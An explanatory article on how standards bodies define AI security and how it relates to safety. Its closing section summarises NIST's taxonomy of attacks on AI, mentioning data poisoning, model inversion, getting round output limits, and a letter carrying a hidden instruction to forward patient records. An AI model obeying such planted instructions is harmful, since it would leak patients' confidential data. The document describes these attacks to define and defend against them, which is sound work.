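# AI security as a part of cybersecurity: what the term covers and where it meets AI safety

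## What do "security" and "safety" mean outside AI?

AI security is the protection of AI systems, including their models and data, against deliberate attack. Since 2025 a UK government code and a European standard have classed it as a subset of cybersecurity, which is the protection of computers, networks and data. Governments, companies and researchers also use the term more loosely to mean dealing with the dangers AI poses to national security, preventing misuse, or sometimes roughly the same thing as AI safety, which is the prevention of harm that AI systems cause.

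Both words come from older branches of engineering. People who build aircraft, railways, power stations and computer networks have argued for decades over what separates security problems from safety problems. They have developed a useful vocabulary, and many cases remain hard to classify.

### Assets, adversaries and vulnerabilities

Security engineers begin with an *asset*, which is something worth protecting. In a doctor's surgery, this might be the patient records kept on a computer. An *adversary* is a person or group who wants to do something to the asset against its owner's wishes, such as a thief who hopes to sell the records. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that the adversary can exploit, such as a password on a note stuck to the receptionist's screen. The *threat* is the prospect that the thief will read the note, log in and copy the records. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun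 and Shroff, 2025) describes a security problem as the interplay of asset, adversary and vulnerability. The note is a security problem only because someone might exploit it, and a thief who couldn't read it would need another way in.

Cybersecurity traditionally protects three properties of an asset. *Résilience intégrée de la sécurité et de la sûreté des systèmes* (Ruault, Kolski and colleagues, 2016) defines them for information systems. *Confidentiality* means that nobody reads information without authorisation. *Integrity* means that nobody improperly alters the information or the way the system processes it. *Availability* means that authorised people can always access it. A thief who copies patient files from a doctor's surgery breaks confidentiality. An intruder who changes a patient's penicillin allergy from "yes" to "no" breaks integrity, and one who encrypts the files and demands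 a ransom breaks availability, because the doctor can no longer open them.

Nobody can prove that the surgery is secure. Ruault and colleagues point out that engineers cannot know every attack strategy in advance, so they can at most reach a level of confidence that they judge sufficient.

### Hazards and accidents

Safety engineers begin with the harm and work backwards to the conditions that could produce it. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide on safety in standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) lists the usual sources of such risk: failures, design defects, environmental disturbances, operators' mistakes and foreseeable misuse. A system can also be dangerous when nothing is broken. For example, a car's perception software may work as built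 and still miss a pedestrian in poor light.

The central term is *hazard*. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) defines it as a system state or set of conditions that leads to a loss when combined with particular worst-case conditions in the environment. For example, it is a hazard if the surgery's prescribing software shows a dose ten times too high. It becomes an accident when a hurried nurse gives the dose without checking it.

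Engineers then grade each hazard. Ruault and colleagues reproduce the matrix of a US military standard, MIL-STD-882E, which has five grades of likelihood, from frequent to improbable, and four of severity, from catastrophic to negligible. Each pairing gives a level of risk, which engineers use to decide where to work first. Menon and Vidalis explain that the governing rule in the UK is to reduce a safety risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which leaves some flexibility in how to do it.

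Hazards lead to accidents much as vulnerabilities lead to security incidents, and some engineers use nearly the same method to look for both. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) goes further and treats a threat as one type of hazard, so a safety analysis can often include the security analysis when harm is the main concern.

The parallel between safety and security is weakest where engineers estimate likelihood. Past failures are a fair guide to future ones as long as nobody chooses when they happen. Safety engineers can use such statistics because their opponent is, as Cuoq (2012) puts it in *Security and safety*, a "harsh but neutral universe". A fault that chance triggers once in a million uses is a small risk, but an attacker who controls the route to it can trigger it every time, as Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Risk Management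 Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. Security engineers therefore tend to plan for the worst case. The book chapter *The Notion of Security Risk* rejects probability as part of the definition of security risk altogether. Common practice is less strict, and widely used scoring schemes do try to rate how likely a vulnerability is to cause trouble, though critics call the scores subjective.

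### The checksum and the key

Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a standard example from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. She uses a public rule, the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), to compute a short number from the message, and attaches this checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*). Bob receives a message *m′*, which may differ from *m*. He computes CRC(*m′*) and compares it with *S*. If the numbers differ, something changed on the way.

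A toy checksum adds up the digits of the message and keeps the last digit of the sum. For a payment of 120, the checksum is 3. If noise turns 120 into 170, Bob computes 8, notices the mismatch and asks Alice to send the message again. Real checksums catch far more errors. A 32-bit checksum misses a randomly scrambled message about once in four billion times.

Now suppose an adversary, Eve, is on the line and wants Bob to pay 920. The rule is public, so she computes the checksum of 920, which is 1, and sends Bob both numbers. His check passes. It would pass for any amount she chose, and a longer checksum would not help because she could compute that too.

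Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), where *k* is a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Bob recomputes the code from the message and the key. Eve can still change the amount, but she cannot work out the matching code without *k*. The code lets Bob check the message's integrity and its authenticity, meaning that it came from someone who holds the key. Alice still has to encrypt the amount to keep it confidential, and neither measure stops Eve from cutting the line.

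Bob could receive the same wrong number in both cases. Error-detecting codes protect against noise, but an engineer who has planned only for noise is unprotected against Eve, because defending against her requires cryptography.

### Malice, and the direction of harm

The example rests on what one may call the *cause test*: if somebody meant to do harm, the problem is one of security, and if nobody did, it is one of safety. Burns, McDermid and Dobson gave a more detailed version in their 1992 paper "On the Meaning of Safety and Security", which Paul (2016), in *Recommendations for Security and Safety Co-engineering*, summarises. They compared the chains of causes that lead to harm:

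- A computer system is *safety-critical* if its failure, together with the standing conditions around it, is enough to harm something that matters.
- A computer system is *security-critical* if its failure creates a vulnerability, and harm follows only when some free agent exploits that vulnerability in an attack.

The tenfold dose fits the safety chain, because the software's error and a busy ward are enough to cause harm. A server that exposes patient files to the internet fits the security chain, because nobody suffers until someone takes the files. The computer has failed in both cases, but in the security chain the harm also depends on another person's decision. Burns and colleagues wrote their definitions in a formal notation, although the computer scientist John Rushby doubted that it counted as one, since it came with no rules for deducing anything. The notation is better read as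 a way of sorting cases.

Other engineers use a *direction test*. Safety concerns harm that a system causes to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that the surroundings cause to the system. Zhao takes this test from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, and adds that it is not a complete definition.

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) present the two tests together in *The SEMA referential framework*. They reviewed existing definitions of "security" and "safety" and looked for the underlying differences, which the name SEMA summarizes as System or Environment, Malicious or Accidental. They then mapped the definitions used in three sectors (power grids, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks) onto the framework, which exposed inconsistencies and overlaps. Four incidents at the surgery show how the two tests can give different results.

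| | The system suffers the harm | The system harms people or things around it |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidental cause** | A burst pipe ruins the server. Cause test: safety. Direction test: security. | A software fault multiplies a dose by ten. Both tests: safety. |
| **Malicious cause** | A thief wipes the records. Both tests: security. | An intruder raises a dose to poison a patient. Cause test: security. Direction test: safety. |

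The words "security" and "safety" seem clearer than they are, perhaps because people usually think of cases like the wiped records and the faulty dose. Engineers disagree about how to classify the burst pipe and the poisoned patient. Karanikas (2018), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security*, reports that the engineering company ABB counts interference with a system's proper operation as a security problem whether or not anyone intended it. Interpretations of SEMA also differ. Karanikas reads it as limiting "security" to malicious risks that come from outside and may affect the system. Li and Hankin (2015), in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, read it as also covering malicious harm to the environment, which plainly makes the poisoning a security matter.

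Qi and colleagues suggest resolving the poisoning case by splitting it into stages. The intruder's change to the record is a failure of security, and the injury that follows is a matter of safety. This works well when an incident has a clear sequence, and it explains why many engineers regard security as a precondition of safety. It does not settle which team should have prevented the injury.

Some events are harder to classify as either security or safety. In 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 deliberately crashed the aircraft, but the authorities investigated it as a safety event, which Karanikas notes with some surprise. The co-pilot was also part of the system, so he does not fit the picture of an outside attacker. At Fukushima in 2011, a natural disaster damaged a nuclear plant, which then contaminated the land around it, so harm passed both into and out of the plant without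 any malice.

Karanikas concludes that intention should refer to the outcome, not the action, because many accidents begin with a deliberate act that seemed right at the time. Karanikas also concludes that the direction test depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Poisoning the patient is harm to the surgery's system if that system is the whole practice, patients included, but harm to someone outside it if the system is only the computers. The cause test avoids that difficulty, but it requires investigators to know what somebody intended.

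Measures that serve safety can also defeat security, and vice versa. A building's doors should stay open in a fire so that people can get out, but stay shut to keep intruders out. Li and Hankin give the example of a hypothetical pipeline whose pump and valve must switch off when a sensor gives an abnormal reading. A backup mechanism switches them off even if an attack has jammed the main connections, but a security patch accidentally blocks that backup.

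### Languages with one word

English has separate words for security and safety, but some languages often use one word for both. The information-systems scholar Spiekermann gives the examples of German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet*. French *sécurité* can also cover both, and Schön (2010) complains in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* that this confuses even well-informed readers. Some French engineers, including Ruault and colleagues, reserve *sécurité* for malicious risks and use *sûreté* for accidental ones.

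Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and Zhao argues that this causes practical problems. Suppose the makers of a self-driving car claim to have dealt with every hazardous scenario they identified. That claim would no longer hold if an attacker got past the signature check on software updates and changed the settings of the car's perception system. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may ask whether the hazard analysis was thorough but never ask who might attack the update channel. A careful engineer can still make the distinction, but has to make it again in every document. Zhao proposes a separate word, *anbao*, for security in technical writing, but would keep *anquan* in the names of existing laws and standards, where it is already fixed.

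### The parts of an AI system

Ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote, while an AI model draws its knowledge from data. Carnegie Mellon University's *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026) lists this as one of several differences that give rise to new attack surfaces, meaning places where an adversary can try to get in. An AI system is the model together with the software, data, tools and computers through which people use it. Suppose the surgery buys an assistant that answers doctors' questions and drafts prescriptions.

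The model's *training data* are the texts and other examples it learned from. Training uses these to set the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere. The *prompt* is what the model receives in use, including the doctor's question, the supplier's standing instructions, and perhaps a patient's record or a letter from a hospital. *Connected tools* let the model do more than produce text. If the surgery links the assistant to its appointment book and prescribing software, the model can move a patient's visit or change a dose.

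## How do standards bodies define AI security?

On 31 January 2025 the UK government published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a set of voluntary rules for organisations that build or run AI systems. A note on terminology in its scope section describes AI security as "a subset of cyber security" but does not specify which part of cybersecurity the subset includes. The Code's glossary defines data poisoning, prompts and guardrails, but not AI security.

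The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) took over the text and published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It then put the specification through the longer procedure for a European standard, which ran from September to December 2025. National standards organisations voted in favour, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, an Australian trade article. The resulting standard is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

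ETSI kept the phrase about a subset and completed the sentence. Its standard uses "AI security" for any cybersecurity issue within the scope of its provisions. This is more a cross-reference than a definition, because readers have to consult the provisions to learn what AI security covers.

Neither document is law, but a European standard carries more weight than a technical specification. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The UK government plans to align its Code with ETSI's text, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British technology trade association techUK.

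### What the UK consultation excluded

The UK government set out the limits of the subject more explicitly when it consulted on a draft of the Code from 15 May to 9 August 2024. The draft drew on guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had issued in 2023 with the backing of agencies from 18 countries. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* limited the work to cybersecurity risks *to* AI, and excluded both safety and cybersecurity risks that *stem from* AI.

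If an attacker tampers with the training data of the prescribing assistant at the surgery from the previous section, that is a risk to AI and falls within the scope. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write an email that tricks the receptionist into giving up a password, the risk comes from AI and falls outside the scope. If the assistant invents a drug interaction without having been attacked, that is a safety problem, which is also outside the scope.

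The UK government called cybersecurity "an essential precondition" for the safety of AI systems, and many engineers in other fields see the relation between security and safety the same way. The government left out safety and AI-driven cyberattacks because other parts of government were already working on them, so the exclusion reflects how it divided the work at least as much as a theory of what security is.

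The UK's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 replies. Of the 116 who answered the main question, 80% supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and 11% opposed it. Some opponents saw no need for a new standard, while others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately. Respondents also asked for changes to the list of people with duties under the code and for more detail on how to implement it.

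After the consultation, the government added a thirteenth principle, on what to do with a model at the end of its life, as well as the glossary and the scope section that contains the "subset" phrase. Neither that scope section nor ETSI's repeats the exclusions from the consultation. A company that read only the European standard would not learn that the British government had excluded safety when drafting the standard's source.

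### Five phases and thirteen principles

ETSI assigns duties to groups of people. In the surgery's case, the company that built the assistant is the *developer* and the surgery is the *system operator*. A *data custodian* controls who may use the data and keeps the data accurate, and the doctors are *end-users*. ETSI also defines *affected entities*, despite the name, as people and technologies that AI systems do not directly affect. Within each provision, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

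The thirteen principles follow an AI system through five phases:

- *Secure design* has four principles. Organisations train their staff to recognise AI threats, design the system for security as well as performance, assess threats and manage risks, and keep humans responsible for the system. The surgery would give the assistant access to the appointment book only if the assistant needed it to do its job.
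- *Secure development* has five. Organisations keep track of their assets and protect them, secure their infrastructure, secure their supply chain, document data, models and prompts, and test the system. The developer also publishes a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each model component that it passes on, so that the surgery can check that it has received the genuine one.
- *Secure deployment* has one, on communication with users. The surgery explains to its doctors how it will use and store their data, and in what ways the assistant tends to fail.
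- *Secure maintenance* has two, on updates and on monitoring. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests.
- *Secure end of life* has one. An organisation that retires a model or hands it to someone else deletes the relevant data and settings securely.

Some of this could apply to any software, but ETSI also recommends that threat assessments consider attacks particular to AI, including data poisoning (tampering with training data) and model inversion (inferring sensitive facts about the training data from the model's outputs). It requires developers who use public training data to document where they obtained it. Developers often discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and a record of each web address and download time lets them check whether a reported attack affected the model.

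ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain even after an organisation has applied these measures.

### Provisions that reach beyond attacks

Several provisions apply whether or not anybody attacks the system. The broadest requires designing AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. An unexpected input to the surgery's assistant might come from an attacker or from a doctor who pastes in half a letter, and a power cut can also make a server fail. Under the cause test, this requirement belongs to both security and safety.

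ETSI also recommends that operators study their logs to check that models "continue to produce desired outputs". It gives data poisoning and data drift as two examples of why they might not. Data drift occurs when the data a system receives in use gradually becomes less like its training data. Suppose the assistant begins to suggest wrong doses more often. Somebody may have tampered with the training data, or the surgery may have taken on many elderly patients of a kind that was rare in that data. The log may look the same in both cases, so an operator looking for poisoning will end up investigating drift as well.

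ETSI has a separate principle for human oversight. It recommends that developers build in ways for people to oversee the system and make its outputs easy for the responsible person to assess. If an organisation relies on oversight to control a risk, it must build and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work. A doctor who checks each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy may catch a dose ten times too high, whether an intruder or a software fault caused it.

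The standard refers to safety explicitly in its definition of *guardrails*, which ETSI describes as constraints on an AI system's outputs and behaviour, "ensuring safety, reliability, and alignment with ethical or operational guidelines". Only one provision mentions guardrails, and it recommends but does not require that developers include them in the security documentation. ETSI sets no requirement for what the guardrails should prevent the assistant from telling a patient.

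EN 304 223 includes these provisions mostly because an operator cannot detect or survive attacks without them. They also serve safety, but they do not make it a safety standard. A safety engineer would assess how badly a wrong dose could injure someone and how often that might happen, and EN 304 223 does not require this analysis.

ETSI may go further on generative AI. IDM reports that ETSI has planned a technical report, TR 104 159, to apply the standard's principles to deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright. A video generator that works as designed and hasn't been attacked can produce a fake video of a doctor promoting a bogus cure. If ETSI treats such a video as an AI security problem, it will go well beyond the risks to AI that the UK consultation set out to address.

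### ENISA's narrow and broad scopes

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had run into the same overlap two years before the UK published its Code. In a report for the agency, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023), in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, distinguished three relations between AI and cybersecurity:

- *Cybersecurity of AI* concerns the vulnerabilities of AI models and algorithms, and their lack of robustness.
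- *AI to support cybersecurity* means that defenders, including the police, use AI as a tool.
- *Malicious use of AI* means that attackers use AI to create more sophisticated attacks.

The report focuses on the cybersecurity of AI and gives two possible interpretations of the term. The narrow interpretation is protection against attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an AI system's components, data and processes. The broad interpretation adds features that make a system trustworthy: data quality, oversight, robustness, accuracy, explainability, transparency and traceability.

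Bezombes and colleagues adopted the narrow interpretation but did not keep strictly to it, because they thought the links between security and trustworthiness were too important to ignore. They gave the example of oversight, which helps people run a complicated system from day to day and notice the strange behaviour that a cyberattack can cause. Data quality also matters for both security and trustworthiness. If a picture of a dog in a training set is labelled "wolf", someone may have mislabelled it by mistake or to sabotage the model, and checking the labels can find the error in either case.

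ETSI's EN 304 223 falls between the two interpretations. Its stated purpose is narrow, to protect AI systems from cyber threats, but the means it includes are oversight, explainable outputs and traceable data. The similarity to the ENISA report may not be a coincidence, because Scott Cadzow co-wrote that report and chairs the ETSI committee responsible for the standard.

The argument for the broad interpretation, that oversight helps to detect attacks, also applies to many other things, including well-rested staff. If everything that supports security counts as part of it, the term no longer distinguishes one kind of work from another. Bezombes and colleagues avoided this problem by writing that trustworthiness features "support and complement" cybersecurity, so the features can be useful to cybersecurity without being part of it.

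### NIST: separate traits and three focus areas

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats safety and security as separate traits of a trustworthy AI system. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, lists seven such traits, including "safe" and "secure and resilient". Under defined conditions, a safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A secure system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use.

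An AI system can be safe or secure without being both. The surgery's assistant might resist every intruder and still recommend a dangerous dose, or it might give excellent advice while leaking patient records to anyone who asked. NIST's distinction between safety and security is not exactly one between accidents and attacks. NIST counts resilience as part of security, and resilience includes the ability to recover from any unexpected adverse event, such as a flood.

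NIST classifies attacks on machine learning in a separate report, NIST AI 100-2, and is now writing a guide for cybersecurity teams. The guide builds on NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which groups a security team's work under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft of the guide released in December 2025, applies these functions to three focus areas.

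*Secure* covers protecting AI systems and the supply chains, data and infrastructure they depend on. *Defend* covers using AI for cyber defence, for example to find the few alerts among thousands that indicate a real intrusion. *Thwart* covers resisting attackers who use AI, perhaps to write malicious emails or to find weaknesses faster than a security team can fix them.

ENISA described almost the same three relations in 2023. Megas and colleagues cover all three in one document because a single security team has to deal with them all, and because work in each area helps with the other two. For example, an AI tool that detects intrusions is less useful if an attacker can corrupt it, and knowing how attackers use AI helps a team decide what to protect.

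The UK consultation excluded AI-enabled attacks and the American draft includes them, but the disagreement is smaller than it appears because the draft covers the wider subject of AI and cybersecurity. Megas and colleagues use the phrase "securing AI system components" only for the draft's Secure area, which is close to what the UK government meant by AI security.

In explaining why organisations need the guide, Megas and colleagues note that AI can make mistakes, give confident but incorrect answers and leak sensitive data, and that attackers can manipulate it. Their statement of scope excludes "considerations beyond cybersecurity", but leaves unclear, for example, whether a confident wrong answer counts as a cybersecurity matter when no attacker caused it. They also decline to define "AI", so that the guide will stay useful as the technology changes.

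NIST has not finished the guide. It took comments on the preliminary draft until 30 January 2026 and held a workshop that month. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the themes participants raised. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May and gives the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

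On the project's web page, NIST now calls it the *Cyber SI Profile*, where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". Despite the name, NIST uses the term there for existing technology, such as systems that generate text and images. The project still covers the same three areas, which NIST now calls the cybersecurity of SI systems, SI-enabled cyber attacks and SI-enabled cyber defence. The December 2025 draft still has "AI" in its title.

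### From "failures" to "compromises" in ISO/IEC 27090

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, published their own standard on the subject on 14 October 2026. The committee behind ISO/IEC 27090 changed its title several times along the way:

- In 2023 Bezombes and colleagues listed it as guidance for addressing "security threats and failures" in AI systems.
- The next draft was ISO/IEC's *Guidance for addressing security threats to artificial intelligence systems* (2025). The word "failures" had gone from the title, but it remained in the description of the scope.
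- By March 2026 the final draft was ISO/IEC's *Guidance for addressing security threats and compromises to artificial intelligence systems* (2026), and "compromises" had replaced "failures" in the scope as well.
- The June edition was ISO/IEC's *Addressing security threats and compromises to artificial intelligence systems* (2026), without the word "guidance". The German standards body DIN still listed it under a German title that included *Fehlern*, meaning errors.
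- The published version is ISO/IEC's *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026).

An AI system can fail without anyone causing it to, but a compromise in cybersecurity normally means that someone has gained access or control that they should not have, or has damaged the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. The new word, "compromise", therefore brings the standard closer to ENISA's narrow interpretation. The committee may not have meant to exclude every accident, since people sometimes call an accidental leak a compromise too, but "failures" in the title would have suggested a much broader scope.

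The published standard is also narrower in scope because it covers threats and compromises *specific to* AI systems, while the 2025 draft covered security threats and failures in AI systems. Theft of the surgery's server would threaten the assistant, but this threat isn't specific to AI systems because it would affect any other program on that server in the same way.

### The EU AI Act and its draft standard

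The European Union's AI Act treats errors and faults separately from attacks. Article 15 sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, which include systems used for recruitment and credit scoring. According to a summary by the legal information service Better Regulation, paragraph 4 requires these systems to be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Providers can meet this requirement with backups and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5, as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

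Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that both robustness and cybersecurity require resilience against disruptions to performance. Article 15 of the Act separates these disruptions by cause, with faults and user mistakes under paragraph 4 and interference by intruders under paragraph 5. ETSI covers attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure in a single provision.

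Article 15 of the Act refers to "unauthorised" third parties, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 76*, part of the Act's introduction, refers to "malicious" ones. Suppose a curious patient finds a way to change other people's appointments through a surgery's booking assistant. The patient is unauthorised but perhaps not malicious. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the wording of Article 15 should prevail. Neither phrase clearly covers an employee who has permission to use the system and corrupts it, because it is doubtful that an employee counts as a third party.

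The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18282, to help companies comply with paragraph 5. The draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), defines cybersecurity for AI systems as the activities needed to make a system resilient against malicious third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, behaviour or performance, or to compromise its security properties. That wording comes from the recital, but the draft's introduction uses "unauthorized third parties", as the article does.

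A company that applies the draft first describes the circumstances in which the system operates and lists the assets that need protection. It then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which of the resulting risks matter, chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. The five kinds of measures prevent an attack, detect it, respond to it, resolve it, or control its consequences. For example, a developer might prevent data poisoning by restricting who can edit the training data. If an attack got through, the developer might resolve it by removing the bad data and retraining the model.

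The draft covers data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components that a developer uses in training), inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. A flaw is not itself an attack, but the introduction refers to the "exploitation of model flaws", which suggests that flaws are included because attackers can exploit them.

Of the documents in this section, prEN 18282 has one of the narrowest definitions. It leaves safety matters to other standards and does not replace the rules on human oversight, data governance or fundamental rights. It also excludes "conventional cybersecurity", which CEN-CENELEC uses to mean all cybersecurity that is not specific to AI. If a thief uses a stolen password to enter a developer's network and copy a model's weights, ETSI's provisions on access control and infrastructure apply directly. The draft prEN 18282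 largely leaves protection of the password and network to other standards, although it does cover attackers who reconstruct a model by studying its answers.

In 2023 Bezombes and colleagues observed that CEN and CENELEC had one joint committee for cybersecurity, which worked with the narrow interpretation, and another for AI, which worked with the broad one. They warned that the two committees might deal with trustworthiness separately. Although the AI committee worked with the broad interpretation, it wrote a narrow cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, because it was also preparing standards on risk management, human oversight, logging and transparency.

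The draft is not yet a standard. The public enquiry in Germany ran until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's listing for *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). CEN and CENELEC have opened a faster route for delayed AI standards. If the enquiry is positive, they can skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A list from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité shows a related standard on quality management as complete and prEN 18282 as still under development.

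Companies also have more time than the Act originally gave them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS.

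### Singapore and China

Singapore makes almost the same distinction as the UK consultation, but in the guidelines themselves. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore announced them in *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). They are voluntary and cover an AI system from planning to disposal. An organisation identifies its risks, ranks them by their impact and the resources available, applies controls, and then evaluates the remaining risk.

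The guidelines address cybersecurity risks to AI systems. They exclude AI safety, fairness and transparency, as well as the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, disinformation and deepfake scams. The agency accepts that some of its recommended actions may overlap with these areas. The OECD, an international economic organisation, notes in its policy database that the guidelines exclude AI safety, but still tags them "AI Safety". An addendum of 17 June 2026 extends the guidelines to AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text. The law firm Rahmat Lim describes the addendum in *CSA publishes addendum to guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems* (2026).

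China includes in AI security much of what Singapore leaves out. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, part of a series on cybersecurity technology, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. The standard was published in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November that year. It covers the content that a model produces as well as the sources of training data and the protection of models. The risks it lists include content that threatens state power, discrimination, violations of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate for sensitive uses such as medical information.

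If the surgery's assistant told a patient with a penicillin allergy to take penicillin, the mistake could fall within the Chinese standard even though nobody had attacked anything. China's regulators treat the control of online content as part of their work on cybersecurity, and the standard extends that practice to AI. Language may have made this easier, since the standard's title uses *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", both in the Chinese term for cybersecurity and for the requirements themselves. Language cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a committee writing in Chinese could still have left content out.

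### The definitions compared

| Body | Document | Date | What is inside | What is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bezombes and colleagues, for ENISA | Report on AI cybersecurity and standards | March 2023 | Narrow scope: attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Broad scope: also trustworthiness features | AI as a tool for defenders or attackers, which the report names but does not pursue |
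| NIST | AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | "Secure and resilient" as one trait, including recovery from unexpected events | Safety, which is a separate trait in the same framework |
| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Guidelines on Securing AI Systems | October 2024 | Cybersecurity risks to AI systems | AI safety, fairness, transparency, misuse of AI in cyberattacks, disinformation and scams |
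| UK government | Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | January 2025 | AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, in 13 principles | Safety and cyber risks that stem from AI, but only in the 2024 consultation |
| China's standards authorities | GB/T 45654-2025 | April 2025 | Training data, model security and the content that models generate | No general exclusion of content safety |
| ETSI | EN 304 223 | December 2025 | Attacks on AI systems, with some provisions on failure, drift and human oversight | AI systems that academics build only for research |
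| Megas and colleagues, for NIST | Cyber AI Profile, now Cyber SI Profile (preliminary draft) | December 2025 | Protection of AI systems, AI for cyber defence, and defence against AI-enabled attacks | Considerations beyond cybersecurity |
| ISO/IEC | ISO/IEC 27090 | October 2026 | Security threats and compromises specific to AI systems | Threats that are not specific to AI |
| European Union | AI Act, Article 15(5) | 2024; applies to Annex III systems from December 2027 | Attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit vulnerabilities in high-risk systems | Errors and faults, which fall under Article 15(4) |
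| CEN-CENELEC | prEN 18282 (draft) | May 2026 | AI-specific attacks by malicious third parties, and model flaws | Conventional cybersecurity; the draft leaves human oversight, data governance and fundamental rights to other rules |

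## Which attacks on models and data does the term cover?

Standards bodies disagree about exactly what AI security covers, but they agree that it includes deliberate attacks on models and on the data that shape them. NIST maintains a detailed public classification of these attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which defines its subject as attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. A model learns its behaviour from examples, so an attacker can change the behaviour by changing the examples, or can look for inputs that the examples did not prepare the model for.

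NIST planned to revise the classification every year, but the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues was still the latest in November 2026.

### How NIST sorts attacks

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by five criteria:

- *Type of system.* Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to its input, as when a program rates a photograph of a mole as harmless or suspicious. Generative AI produces content, as the surgery's prescribing assistant does.
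- *Stage of the life cycle.* An attacker may interfere while the developer is training the model or after people have begun to use it.
- *Goal.* The attacker may want to break the system's availability, its integrity or its privacy. For generative AI there is a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting round the limits that an owner has set on a model's outputs.
- *Capabilities.* Some attackers control part of the training data, the model's parameters or its source code. Others control only what goes into the finished model, or can do no more than ask it questions, which is known as *query access*.
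- *Knowledge.* A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model, a *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing, and *gray-box* attackers fall in between.

"Privacy" here includes what cybersecurity specialists call confidentiality. It covers secrets about the model, such as its weights, as well as secrets about people.

Suppose somebody sends the surgery a letter containing a hidden instruction to forward patient records. The attacker is targeting a generative system in use, with the goal of compromising privacy. The attacker controls a document the model will read and needs to know almost nothing about the model.

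### What NIST leaves out

Failures without an adversary are out of scope. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in design and implementation can make a system inaccurate, but they do not classify such flaws. If the assistant invents a drug interaction, the taxonomy covers the mistake only if somebody induced it.

They also leave out attacks on the platform a model runs on, such as a break-in through an unpatched operating system, and assign them to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. ISO/IEC 27090 likewise leaves out threats that are not specific to AI.

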